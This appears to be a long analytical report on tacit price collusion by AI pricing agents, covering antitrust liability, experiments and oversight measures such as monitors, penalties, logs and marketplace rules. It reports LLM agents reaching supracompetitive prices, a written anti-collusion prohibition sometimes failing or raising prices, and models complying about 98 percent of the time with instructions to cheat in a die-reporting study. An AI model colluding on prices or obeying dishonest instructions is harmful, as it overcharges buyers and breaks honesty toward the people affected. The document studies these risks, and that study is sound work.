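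The US Supreme Court has described the agreement that antitrust law requires as a "meeting of minds". Harrington argues that firms like Alder and Birch would escape liability because neither manager expected the agents to collude, so the managers had no common understanding. A company is liable for its employees and might be liable for its software, but liability through the software would require the agents themselves to have reached an understanding.

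Harrington doubts that pricing algorithms could reach a mutual understanding. He cites the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment of a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions correctly by following written instructions, without understanding his answers. On this view, a program likewise sets prices without understanding them. Even if it did understand them, it would also have to grasp that its rival was pricing high because the rival expected it to do the same.

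The argument looks weaker for language-model agents, which write notes about how a rival will probably respond. But refuting it would not help the buyers much, because courts also ask how the firms reached their understanding, and they allow firms to coordinate through prices alone. Harrington makes this point against lawyers who say that programmers can simply build in compliance with the Sherman Act. He replies that a program complies if it doesn't communicate in ways forbidden to human managers.

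O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* for designing AI agents to obey human laws. This broader proposal has the same limit, because an agent that obeyed the law perfectly could still charge €120.

Making the agent a legal person would not help either, because it has no money of its own to pay with. Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a 2026 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that earlier nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, all acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position, but Alder's agent does, so the problem that personhood would solve does not arise in the grinder case.

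### Fault in choosing, instructing or monitoring

A claim based on fault would depend on what Alder's managers did before and after they switched the agent on. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, has recommended asking whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's collusive behaviour. An authority applying this test would examine design choices and oversight rather than the firm's intent.

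Whether Alder could have predicted collusion depends on when it bought the agent. In 2019, Harrington presumed that managers did not foresee collusion, and noted there was no evidence of learned collusion in real markets. That presumption was fair for a shop that bought software in 2018. Calvano and colleagues published their experiment in 2020, and Fish and colleagues' results and the final version of the German petrol study followed in 2024. A shop that buys such an agent in late 2026 can hardly call the risk unknown.

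But Alder could know only that high prices were possible. How high they go depends on the model its agent runs on and on Birch's agent, which Alder did not choose and cannot inspect.

A duty to monitor requires less foresight from Alder. After six months the manager can see that her price has risen by a fifth, that her costs have not, and that she sells a tenth fewer grinders. She could at least ask why. It is less clear what she must do with the answer. If she has to charge less, the court is in effect setting her price. If she has to change the instructions, she can't be sure of the result, because small changes in wording move these agents' prices in unexpected ways.

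Buyers would also have to show that Alder would have charged less if it had been more careful. Fish and colleagues' agents charged supracompetitive prices even when an instruction encouraged undercutting, so Alder could reply that careful instructions would have saved its customers only part of the €18,000.

A more basic obstacle is that negligence means breaching a duty owed to the person harmed, and a shop generally owes its customers no duty to charge the competitive price. Until a legislature creates one, a court cannot act on evidence that Alder was careless.

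### Do people give vague instructions on purpose?

The instruction "maximise long-run profit" does not mention rivals. A manager may write it because it is her honest goal, or because it spares her from asking for something worse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people give vague instructions for the second reason.

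Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine. The researchers varied how those who delegated could instruct the machine.

| How participants gave the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
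| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and those who did were about as dishonest as those in the first. Köbis and colleagues argue that people who write a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" have to spell out the lie, but turning a dial lets them leave the lying to the machine.

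The results were milder when people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they do for pricing agents. By their own account, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from human agents. Machines and human agents differed more in how often they obeyed. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 percent, while many human agents refused even though Köbis and colleagues paid them to follow instructions.

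This is some reason to distrust a firm that says it asked only for profit. An employee might object if Alder told them to do something shady, and that possibility restrains managers. An obedient agent removes that restraint. But misreporting a die roll is only loosely comparable to pricing, because everyone knows that reporting a six after rolling a one is a lie, whereas raising a price is normal business.

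The difference also matters for prevention. The most effective safeguard in the die experiment was a flat prohibition on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. Alder could add "do not collude", but an agent probably would not recognise its caution about discounts as collusion.

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should stop looking for a state of mind in the machine, and they propose two substitutes. A court can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting with knowledge, recklessness or purpose, a court can hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care.

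Their examples are defamation and copyright. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they argue, the court should treat the chatbot like a defectively designed product and ask whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. It should not ask whether the chatbot was malicious, as it might ask about a journalist. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) similarly proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person.

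Under this approach, Alder and Birch could not excuse themselves by saying that nobody meant to raise prices. It could also help to show that the firms cooperated knowingly, which is the hardest element to establish in Brambilla's reading of European law. But it would not establish an agreement, because a court that attributes to each agent an intention to charge €120 has found two separate intentions, as it would with two human managers who follow each other's prices.

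Ayres and Balkin's own principle supports the same conclusion. They say that nobody should have a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human. Alder must therefore meet at least the legal standard that applies to a human manager, but a human manager may lawfully charge €120.

A stricter rule for software needs a further argument, and Ayres and Balkin's essay supplies part of it. The law often requires proof of a guilty mind because people who fear punishment may also give up innocent activities. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this protection to a program, since it has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself. But the shop that owns the program can be deterred from using a tool that serves its customers well, and in pricing this is the main danger.

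### Harrington's ban on certain pricing programs

Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing programs with certain properties, so that nobody would have to prove an agreement or weigh the effects in each case. A firm could charge any price, but it could not use a program with a reward-punishment strategy to set it.

Investigators could sometimes identify such a program by reading its code, for example if it uses a Q-learning table. For neural networks, Harrington expects them to rely on tests.

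In Alder's case, an investigator could keep costs and demand fixed and change only Birch's past prices. Suppose Birch cuts its price from €120 to €110. If Alder's agent responds with €109 to win back customers and stays there, it appears to be competing. If it drops to €95 for three weeks and then returns to €120, it appears to be enforcing the higher price. Many real responses would fall between the two.

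Harrington does not claim to know which properties to ban. In a toy market with two firms and two prices, he would ban any program whose price depends on the rival's past price, but he says expressly that this would be wrong in practice. He outlines a research programme instead:

1. Run learning programs in simulated markets until some end up competing and others colluding.
2. Look for properties that the colluding programs have and the competing ones lack.
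3. Run the simulations again with those properties forbidden, and check that high prices become rarer and competitive prices stay as they were.

A clear test would also help firms. Alder could have its agent checked regularly and know whether it was complying. For the United States, Harrington suggests enforcing the ban under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't require an agreement. The commission's guidelines at the time called for weighing a practice's benefits against its harms, which doesn't fit well with an outright ban.

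The ban would miss programs that reach high prices without punishing anyone, such as the memoryless programs in Asker and colleagues' work. If Alder's agent had stayed at €120 because it had stopped searching for a better price, it would have passed the test, and Alder's customers would still have paid €20 too much.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. Alder and Birch would each owe their customers €18,000 a month, whatever they knew and however well they supervised their agents. Each gained only €15,000 a month from the price increase, so neither would want to keep its agent as it was. The rule would also give firms a reason to look for safer software, since good intentions would no longer protect them from liability.

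Ayres and Balkin mention a bill that comes close to this, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which two US senators introduced in December 2023. It would have replaced the usual test of intent for securities violations with strict liability, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. But it would have removed the need to prove intent only for conduct that was already illegal, and a high price is not illegal in itself. Strict liability for Alder would therefore need a new rule that makes supracompetitive prices unlawful whenever software produces them.

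A court applying that rule would have to know the competitive price, which the example assumes is €100. If the wholesale price had risen during the same months and raised the competitive price to €110, the true overcharge would be €9,000 per shop, and a court that relied on the old price would award twice as much. If grinders were scarce, the competitive price might be €120, and the shops would owe nothing. A court would have to estimate the competitive price again every time the market changed.

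Alder can also avoid liability easily. It can stop using the agent, keep the price at €120, and have the manager watch Birch's website. If Birch does the same, buyers pay as much as before and no longer have a claim.

### How often would a court punish sensible pricing?

Harrington measures the quality of a ban by a likelihood ratio, the probability that its test flags a colluding program divided by the probability that it flags a competing one. A ratio of 1 would make the test useless. He wants a reasonably high ratio, but even then most firms that fail the test could be innocent.

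Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pricing agents collude, and that a test catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It would flag 40 colluding agents and 95 competing ones, so about 70 percent of the accused firms would be innocent. If the test wrongly flagged only 1 percent of competing agents, about a fifth of the accused would be innocent. Nobody knows what share of real pricing agents collude, so nobody can say how accurate a test would have to be to be fair.

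Mistakes of this kind would hurt buyers as well as firms, because pricing software can also lower prices. Harrington lists its legitimate uses, such as estimating demand, adjusting quickly to new conditions and tailoring prices to customers, and argues that none requires influencing what rivals charge. If so, a ban could still allow these uses.

That separation is less clear than he hoped. When Birch cuts its price, buyers benefit if Alder's agent quickly does the same. But an agent that matches every cut also teaches Birch that cutting is pointless. A cautious lawyer might advise Alder to respond slowly or not at all, and Birch would then face less competition. A court should therefore look for more than a high price and a quick response before punishing Alder, such as evidence that the agent gave up profit to punish Birch, or that Alder knew the agent was doing this and kept it running.

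### Suppliers and model developers

Ayres and Balkin would also give each company that supplies an AI system duties that depend on the company's role. A designer would have to test the system, build in safeguards and correct problems that appear later. Courts would compare the design's risks with its benefits, as they do for other products.

There is now experimental evidence that a supplier's design choices affect prices. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) analysed 966 people who each competed against one other seller. They used a dashboard to write a pricing rule, as many Amazon sellers do, rather than setting prices directly. The rule specified a starting price and what to do after winning or losing the customer. It then ran unchanged for 50 periods, with the two sellers repricing in turn. Costs were zero, prices ran from 2 to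 10, and the cheaper seller made the sale. The competitive benchmark was 2, and joint profit was highest at 10.

All participants could write the same rules. Only the advice and shortcuts on the dashboard differed.

| What the dashboard added | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.43 |
| A neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and a chatbot that promoted profitable strategies | 4.15 |
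| The warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| Advice to start at 10 and match the rival, with a button that filled in the rule | 5.28 |

The neutral chatbot did not significantly change prices, but every other addition raised them. With the button, the profit gain index rose from 0.18 to 0.41, although only 40 percent of the rules in that group were of the matching type.

Alder and Birch use different suppliers, so a second analysis is more relevant. Hillenbrand and colleagues ran the rules people had written in the first round against rules written by people whose dashboard had neither the warning nor the button. The warning still raised prices by about 10 percent and the button by about 20 percent. A supplier can therefore raise prices even if it serves only one of two competitors. The participants were not professional sellers, and they might have chosen differently had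 they known whom they would face. Even so, few of the other grounds for liability have evidence this direct.

The researchers also had language models write the rules. Models that reasoned at length before answering mostly wrote rules that started with a high price and then matched the rival's. When two such models competed, the average price was 5.20, about the same as with the button, though this figure comes from only 15 pairs. Across all combinations of models, including those that did not reason at length, the average was 3.55, close to the average for people without help.

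These results suggest that a buyer might be able to prove that Alder's supplier recommended a rule, that the rule raised prices, and that a plainer dashboard would not have. The supplier would answer that avoiding price wars is ordinary business advice and that Alder was free to ignore the advice. In the United States, it could also argue that the advice is protected speech, an argument that has so far helped RealPage in New York.

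Existing product law also fits the case badly. It mainly covers injuries and damaged property, not overcharges. It often relies on warnings to the customer, but the customer here is Alder, and a warning that a pricing agent may keep prices above the competitive level would make the agent more attractive to it. The people buying grinders would want the warning, but it would not be addressed to them.

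The case against a model developer is weaker still. Its model may set prices for one customer and do unrelated work for another, and the developer usually knows nothing about grinders, Alder or Birch. The developer could make the model refuse all pricing work, but that would block competitive pricing too. But models differ greatly in the prices they reach, and only the developer can retrain one. A duty to test what prices a model reaches and publish the results would be easier to justify than a duty to pay for every overcharge.

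If several companies are liable, a court has to decide how much each one owes. Srinivasan discusses systems in which one company's agent passes tasks to agents built by others, without any person choosing the combination. Alder's agent might get its demand forecast this way. She argues that courts cannot divide fault without a record of what passed between the agents. She suggests three possible rules: each company is liable for the whole loss, each pays in proportion to its fault, or the developer of the coordinating agent is presumed primarily responsible. The first would help buyers most. But if a court also applied it between competitors, Alder could have to pay for losses caused by Birch's prices.

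### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that even if the legal difficulties were resolved, nobody would deserve the blame. According to Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for decisions by autonomous systems that even their makers cannot reliably predict. The argument relies on the usual view that a person is to blame for an outcome only if she could foresee it and had some control over it. Alder's manager did not foresee or choose €120, and neither did anyone at the supplier or the developer. The agent chose it, but an agent is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame. The argument concludes that nobody is to blame, even though the harm is real.

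One reply is that people can be blamed for an earlier decision. Someone who lets an untrained dog off the lead beside a playground does not choose the bite, but we blame her for taking the risk. Ayres and Balkin likewise hold people responsible for deciding to use AI. On this view, the unpredictability that Matthias describes is a reason for caution, and a manager who lets an algorithm she can't predict set her prices can be asked to defend that choice.

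This reply works only if delegating was unreasonable. Buying pricing software is normal and often good for customers, and Alder's decision would have been harmless if Birch had kept a human manager who priced competitively. People also do not seem to regard delegation as wrong in itself. In the experiment in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous towards a language model when another person had chosen to delegate to it as when it had taken over at random. They also generally considered open delegation appropriate.

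A better reply is that Alder decides every month whether to keep using the agent. The manager could not have predicted a price of €120 when she bought it, but after half a year she has seen the price history and the higher profits, and she can switch the agent off. Matthias's conditions for responsibility are then largely met, since she can foresee next month's price and control it. The responsibility gap may be real in the first weeks, but it closes as the evidence accumulates.

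By the sixth month, it is clear who is responsible for the price of Alder's grinders, but it is not clear that charging €120 is wrong. In this case, the main gap in the law is the lack of a prohibition.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a self-driving car whose manufacturer is protected because the occupant takes the blame for an accident, despite having no real authority over the vehicle.

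Suppose Alder employs an analyst to approve its agent's prices. She sees 4,000 prices in an eight-hour day, so she has about seven seconds for each. She did not choose the agent, write its instructions or decide that profit was the only goal, and she cannot see how Birch's agent works. If an authority later asks who set the price of the grinder, the records will show her name. Blaming her would be unfair and would not change the decisions that mattered.

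Having a person in charge may not lower prices much. In Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment, people wrote every rule themselves and still followed the dashboard's suggestions. The researchers conclude that a supplier can raise prices through human control itself. They concede that people without such suggestions priced lower than the models that reasoned at length, so human involvement can still restrain prices if nobody steers people's decisions.

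A small seller that pays $79 a month for repricing software can't examine the program or negotiate its default settings. If only firms that deploy the software are liable, the seller owes its customers the full overcharge, while the supplier that recommended the pricing rule keeps its fee and continues to recommend the rule to others.

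## Oversight of agents that price, bid and trade

Customers who sued over the price of coffee grinders would already have overpaid for months, and under current law they would probably lose. Oversight can start earlier. A supplier can test an agent before selling it, and a deployer can restrict the agent's data and goals. A marketplace can change the rules under which agents compete, and an authority can intervene if prices still rise.

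### Testing an agent in a simulated market

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026), a survey of measures against collusion, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid recommend deploying agents in stages. An agent first runs in a simulation, then in a real market with low stakes. It goes into full use only if it has resisted collusion in both.

Simulations with language models are cheap. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the main experiment of Fish and colleagues with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and then tested three ways of lowering prices, all for about $100 in fees.

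The results of a single run can be misleading, though. Garra used the same two instruction texts as Fish and colleagues, the profit text and the undercutting text. With the profit text, 16 of 21 runs ended above the competitive price. A supplier that ran the test once would therefore have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing nothing wrong. With three runs, the chance that all looked competitive would have been about 1 percent.

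A good result for one model may not hold for another. With the undercutting text, GPT-4 agents charged well above the competitive price, while DeepSeek agents charged below it on average. If a supplier switches to a new model, the deployer needs to test again, against realistic rivals, even if the instructions stay the same.

### Restricting data and objectives

A deployer can keep competitors' confidential data out of its software and check that it has. But tacit collusion needs only public prices, which a single deployer has little reason to ignore. Restricting public prices is a job for a marketplace or an authority. Idowu and colleagues cite a European Commission case against container shipping companies that had publicly announced future price increases. The Commission made the companies stop publishing non-binding announcements but did not fine them.

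For AI agents, the survey suggests delaying competitors' data or releasing only averages, so that no seller can tell which competitor undercut the others. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, hiding one seller's prices from the other lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. This is hard to enforce in retail, because software can read the prices that competitors post online for customers.

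Changing an agent's objective can also reduce collusion. Keppo and colleagues' agents priced competitively when told to ignore future profit. Idowu and colleagues report that Chica and co-authors (2024) penalized Q-learning programs for charging more than the market average, and that collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. However, no firm would adopt such a penalty on its own, and a seller with a better product or higher costs has a good reason to charge more than average.

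### Telling the agent not to collude

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions. Garra added a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained supracompetitive pricing. The table compares the warning with the two other measures, which changed the market instead of the instructions. Each price is an average over seven runs.

| What Garra changed | Price with the profit text | Price with the undercutting text | Competitive price |
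|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the instructions | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

With the profit text, the warning cut the excess over the competitive price by more than half, but six of the seven runs still ended above that price. With the undercutting text, the average price rose slightly, and the number of runs above the competitive price went from two to four. These increases may be due to chance, but the warning may also have drawn the agents' attention to high prices, much as Fish and colleagues' attempt to make agents care less about the future led the agents to write more about price wars.

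A longer and more explicit prohibition had almost no effect in an experiment that Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues report in *Institutional AI* (2026). Two firms each make the same two products and choose quantities instead of prices. Each firm makes one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The suspected collusion is market division, in which each firm leaves one product to the other. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation or the markets' concentration exceeded its level in the one-shot equilibrium. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the firms, in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules.

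The written prohibition barred agents from coordinating output, dividing the market by product, and restricting output to raise prices. It also said that their decisions might be monitored. With the prohibition, the average score fell from 3.10 to 3.02, and the share of runs with the most severe score fell from 50 to 44 percent. For two GPT-5 Mini agents, however, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

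The same text told each agent to choose the quantities that maximised its own firm's profit. An agent that makes mostly its cheaper product can judge that it is following this instruction. A flat prohibition worked well in the die-rolling experiment of Köbis and colleagues, but every agent in that experiment could identify the false reports.

### Penalties while the agent runs

Garra's penalty works through the profit that the agent sees. A simulated regulator does the following in each period:

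1. It measures how far the average price lies between the competitive and the monopoly price, averaged over the last 25 periods.
2. It converts this into a probability of detection. The probability is 2 percent if the price has covered no more than a fifth of the distance, and 66 percent if both sellers stay at the monopoly price. A recent price increase raises it further.
3. It adds up each seller's overcharges, with older ones gradually fading, and multiplies a share of the total by the probability of detection. It subtracts the result from the seller's profit.

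At the monopoly price, a seller earns 33.8 per period before the penalty. The penalty is about 16.3, which leaves the seller with less than the 22.3 it would earn under competition. Milder collusion still earns more than competition. If both sellers stay at 1.65, each earns 28.9 and loses about 2 to the penalty, which leaves 26.9. The agents settled on much lower prices than that, although Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised the penalty.

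So a penalty can restrain an agent that doesn't know the rule. But this regulator could calculate the exact competitive price because it knew the exact demand and costs. A real regulator would have to estimate that price, and would punish competitive sellers if its estimate were too low.

The third measure added a seller that charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52. Prices fell the most in this test, but about a fifth of the fall with the profit text reflects the lower competitive price in a market with three sellers. To copy the measure, an authority would need to run or subsidise a real business. Garra accepts that this is hard to justify as light regulation, and that pushing prices below the competitive level isn't necessarily desirable.

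Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested enforcement. In their third set of rules, a simple program searched public market data for signs of collusion, such as synchronised changes in output and unusual specialisation. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended it. A firm could regain its standing after several clean rounds. Every round, each agent received a notice of its own status and its competitor's.

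The average score fell to 1.82, and only 5.6 percent of runs had the most severe score. Scores improved for all six pairings of models. The threat alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

It is unclear whether buyers would have gained. In the earlier experiment that this one repeats, agents often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, the demand formula gives a price of $57.50, so buyers would pay less in the divided market than in the one-shot equilibrium, where the price is $63.33. The paper's figures for excess profit cannot resolve this, because they match a comparison of profit over a whole run with competitive profit in a single round.

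The notices also advised firms to diversify, which directly improved their scores. A firm that follows this advice too far makes more of the product that costs it $50 and less of the one that costs $40. The experiment is good evidence that agents respond to enforced rules even when they ignore written ones, but an authority would need a better target than specialisation.

### Logs that connect each price to a firm

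Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recorded every sanction in a log that allowed new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry carried a digital fingerprint of the rules in force. A similar log for pricing would need to record the deployer, the model version, the instructions, the data the agent received, the price and the time. The supplier could generate this log automatically, and a marketplace could require its sellers to have one.

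Investigators expect to benefit from such records. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, argued in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* that software multiplies the paper trail, because every query to a language model that helps with pricing leaves a log and every changed setting has a timestamp.

A log helps less if a firm can escape its record by replacing the agent. Idowu and colleagues warn that developers can copy or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost and present it as new. Records and penalties should therefore attach to the deployer, which is harder to replace. Even a complete log shows only who set which price and on what information. That may not be enough to establish collusion, because two agents trained on similar data may move their prices together without responding to each other.

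### Limits on price changes

If fast responses help to keep prices high, an authority could make sellers reprice less often, but the effect would be small unless the limit were extreme. In the earlier example with profits of 50, 90 and 20, high prices hold if the discount factor is at least 0.57. For a seller that gives next year's profit half the weight of this year's, the discount factor would fall below that level only if prices stayed fixed for almost ten months at a time, which would be unworkable for a shop whose wholesale prices change every week.

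A marketplace could instead apply each seller's price changes after a short random delay. In simulations, Q-learning programs colluded less when they seldom repriced at the same moment. The delays would have to have the same average length for every seller, because prices can also rise if one seller always responds faster than another, as Brown and MacKay showed.

Limits on the size of a price change prevent accidents such as the $23 million listing for a textbook on flies. They do little to stop a price from rising by 1 percent a week. A limit on increases alone could also discourage discounts, because a seller that cut its price would need longer to return to the old one. The RealPage settlement avoids this by requiring the same limit on increases and decreases.

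### Human approval

Suppose an analyst at Alder, one of the two shops in the grinder example, has to approve every price. Her agent proposes €102 when Birch charges €103. A week later it proposes €104 when Birch charges €105, and so on up to €120. Each proposal is a modest change that undercuts Birch by a euro, so she approves them all. An analyst at Birch approves its price changes too, because they keep the shop close to the market price.

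Neither analyst has made an obvious mistake. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare both price histories and check that costs had not risen. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue more generally that harmful coordination can arise even when each agent looks acceptable in isolation. Approval can also become a habit, as property managers' high acceptance rates for recommended rents suggest.

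Idowu and colleagues note that people cannot review millions of interactions a day, and suggest automated monitoring with human review of the cases that matter. People should also be able to stop an agent. In a pricing department, a manager could approve the objective, the data sources and each new version of the model, and then compare margins with costs once a month. She would make only the decisions that affect how the agent competes, a few dozen a year instead of thousands a day.

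### Marketplace rules that reward price cuts

A marketplace operator sees every seller's prices and decides which offers buyers see first. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two ways of using this power.

The simpler rule shows buyers only the cheapest offers. If sellers compete, they cut prices to cost to be shown. Buyers lose some variety, but in the model they still gain as long as the marketplace shows more than about 37 percent of the products. If the sellers collude successfully, they all charge the same high price and take turns being shown. That price is a little lower than it would be without the rule, but buyers lose more from the smaller choice than they save.

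The second rule also rewards a seller for having cut its price in the past. Suppose Alder and Birch both charge €120, and the marketplace shows only one shop. Alder cuts its price to €110 and becomes the shop shown. Under the simple rule, Birch can take the place back by charging €109. Under the second rule, Alder keeps it unless Alder raises its price or Birch undercuts it by more than a set margin. With a margin of €5, Birch would have to charge less than €105. Retaliation becomes expensive and a price cut stays profitable for longer, so in theory full collusion breaks down even among extremely patient sellers.

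Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on Q-learning programs and measured consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. The simple rule sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 35 percent but sometimes lowered it. The second rule sometimes raised it by more than 75 percent. In the published version (2023), they conclude that a marketplace may have to treat sellers unequally to achieve such gains. Sellers who lose their place despite charging almost the same price will probably object.

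Brero et al. (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, criticise these rules for severely restricting buyers' choice, and propose that the marketplace use reinforcement learning to find better ones. A marketplace also needs a reason to act, and whether its profit rises when prices fall depends on how it charges sellers. This approach would not work for petrol stations, which do not sell through a marketplace that could hide the expensive ones.

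### Changing a market without proving an agreement

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market instead of a suspected cartel. In March 2026, it said that such an investigation may allow it to remedy problems caused by coordination without establishing whether firms had reached a common understanding, or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit. The CMA was discussing software that reacts predictably to rivals, but its reasoning would also apply to agents that learned to coordinate by themselves.

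This power fills much of the gap left by the law on agreements. In the grinder market, an authority could order the marketplace to delay its price data or change how it ranks offers, without having to decide what Alder's manager knew or whether her agent understood anything. It would still have to show that competition was working badly and choose a remedy that helps, but nobody has tried most of the measures described here in a real market. Customers would also not get back what they had overpaid.

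Germany introduced a similar power in 2023. Section 32f of its competition act lets the Federal Cartel Office impose remedies after a sector inquiry if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition, even if no firm has broken the law. The closest US counterpart is the ban on unfair methods of competition that Harrington would use, but it applies to a firm's conduct, not to the condition of a market.

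### Leniency and rewards for informants

Competition authorities offer leniency to firms that confess to a cartel, and some pay individuals who report one. The CMA recently extended its leniency policy to cover exchanges of sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it pays informants up to £250,000. In January 2026, the US Justice Department announced its first such reward, $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online auctions of used cars.

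Glad expects whistleblower rewards to work especially well against collusion through pricing software. A few executives can keep a traditional cartel secret, but engineers, data scientists, product managers and sales staff may all know how a pricing tool works. If a firm spends weeks deciding whether to confess, one of them may report it to the authorities first.

Rewards and leniency help only if there is an offence to report. An engineer may notice that Alder's agent avoids discounts because it predicts that Birch will match them. But if the agents only monitor each other's prices, she has probably found nothing illegal.

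Idowu and colleagues describe an alternative, proposed by Banerjee in 2023, that rewards price cuts instead of confessions. An authority promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if other sellers punish it by cutting theirs. If sellers believe the promise, each wants to be first, prices fall, and the authority never has to pay. In practice, the authority would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, and sellers might take turns colluding and claiming the reward.

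### What authorities expect of firms

The CMA's guidance and Glad's speech are the clearest recent statements of what a firm should do before it lets software set prices.

| Subject | CMA, March 2026 | Glad, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | Do not share it with rivals, even indirectly, or let theirs influence your prices | Know what data enters each tool and where the results go |
| Software that rivals also use | You may break the law if you can reasonably expect it to draw on their confidential data | Document why any pooling of data is lawful |
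| Checks on AI | Audit data and methods where needed; test how wording affects the results; consider explicit anti-collusion constraints | Assess antitrust risk when deploying a tool, and involve compliance staff |
| Possible penalties | Fines of up to 10 percent of annual turnover; disqualification of directors; criminal conviction | Criminal charges against firms and individuals, including prison |

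The CMA could also hold suppliers to account if they use rival firms' confidential data to advise those firms. Its suggestion to test the wording of instructions is well supported, since small changes in wording have changed prices a lot. The evidence for explicit anti-collusion constraints is much weaker, so a firm that adds one should still measure what its agent charges.

Glad discussed how a language model could become the hub of a conspiracy. He noted that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, according to their published terms. If competitors enter confidential data and know that it will shape the advice the others receive, the model could connect them as a shared supplier does. A firm can reduce this risk by choosing a service that does not train on its inputs.

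In Glad's view, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". He rejects "the model did it" as compliance. However, he said he was not announcing a theory for bringing charges, and his examples involve agreements or pooled data. Two shops with separate agents and public prices could follow all of his advice and still charge €120.

A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* says that no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. The 2015 case over posters ended in a plea deal, and the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rental software but chose a civil case. US expectations may change soon. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the department and the Federal Trade Commission asked in February 2026 for views on new guidance for collaboration between competitors,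 including on algorithmic pricing.

### Electricity and financial markets

Antitrust law applies to power companies too. Mayer Brown's *Collusion by Code* (2026) warns energy firms that Glad's remarks matter for software that prices wholesale power, bids in capacity auctions or trades. The remarks concern agreements, so they would not cover generators whose agents had each learned independently to bid high.

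Electricity regulators can see more than most competition authorities. Idowu and colleagues report that these regulators routinely screen bids and prices for signs such as unusually similar prices or several plants withholding capacity together. These signs justify a closer look, but Seredyński and Tsaousoglou found that high offers can also come from network limits.

Auction design can make collusion harder. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that open ascending auctions let bidders signal to each other and punish a rival immediately, while sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others in secret. But secrecy may not be enough to stop learning agents from colluding. The simulated power plants saw only the resulting prices, not each other's offers, and still responded in two markets in ways that looked like punishment.

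Financial markets have a similar problem. An exchange could hide more information about trades to make it harder for programs to detect and punish aggressive trading. But this would not remove the profits that programs earned through shared learning errors in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's study, and it would leave investors with less information.

### What oversight costs

Oversight can harm buyers. Marketplace rules that hide expensive sellers reduce choice, and limits on repricing slow useful price changes as well as harmful ones. A rule that made landlords wait before changing rents would have delayed the rent cuts that pricing software brought in the 2009 recession. After a sudden shortage, a cap on price increases would keep the price low for the first customers and leave the others with nothing to buy.

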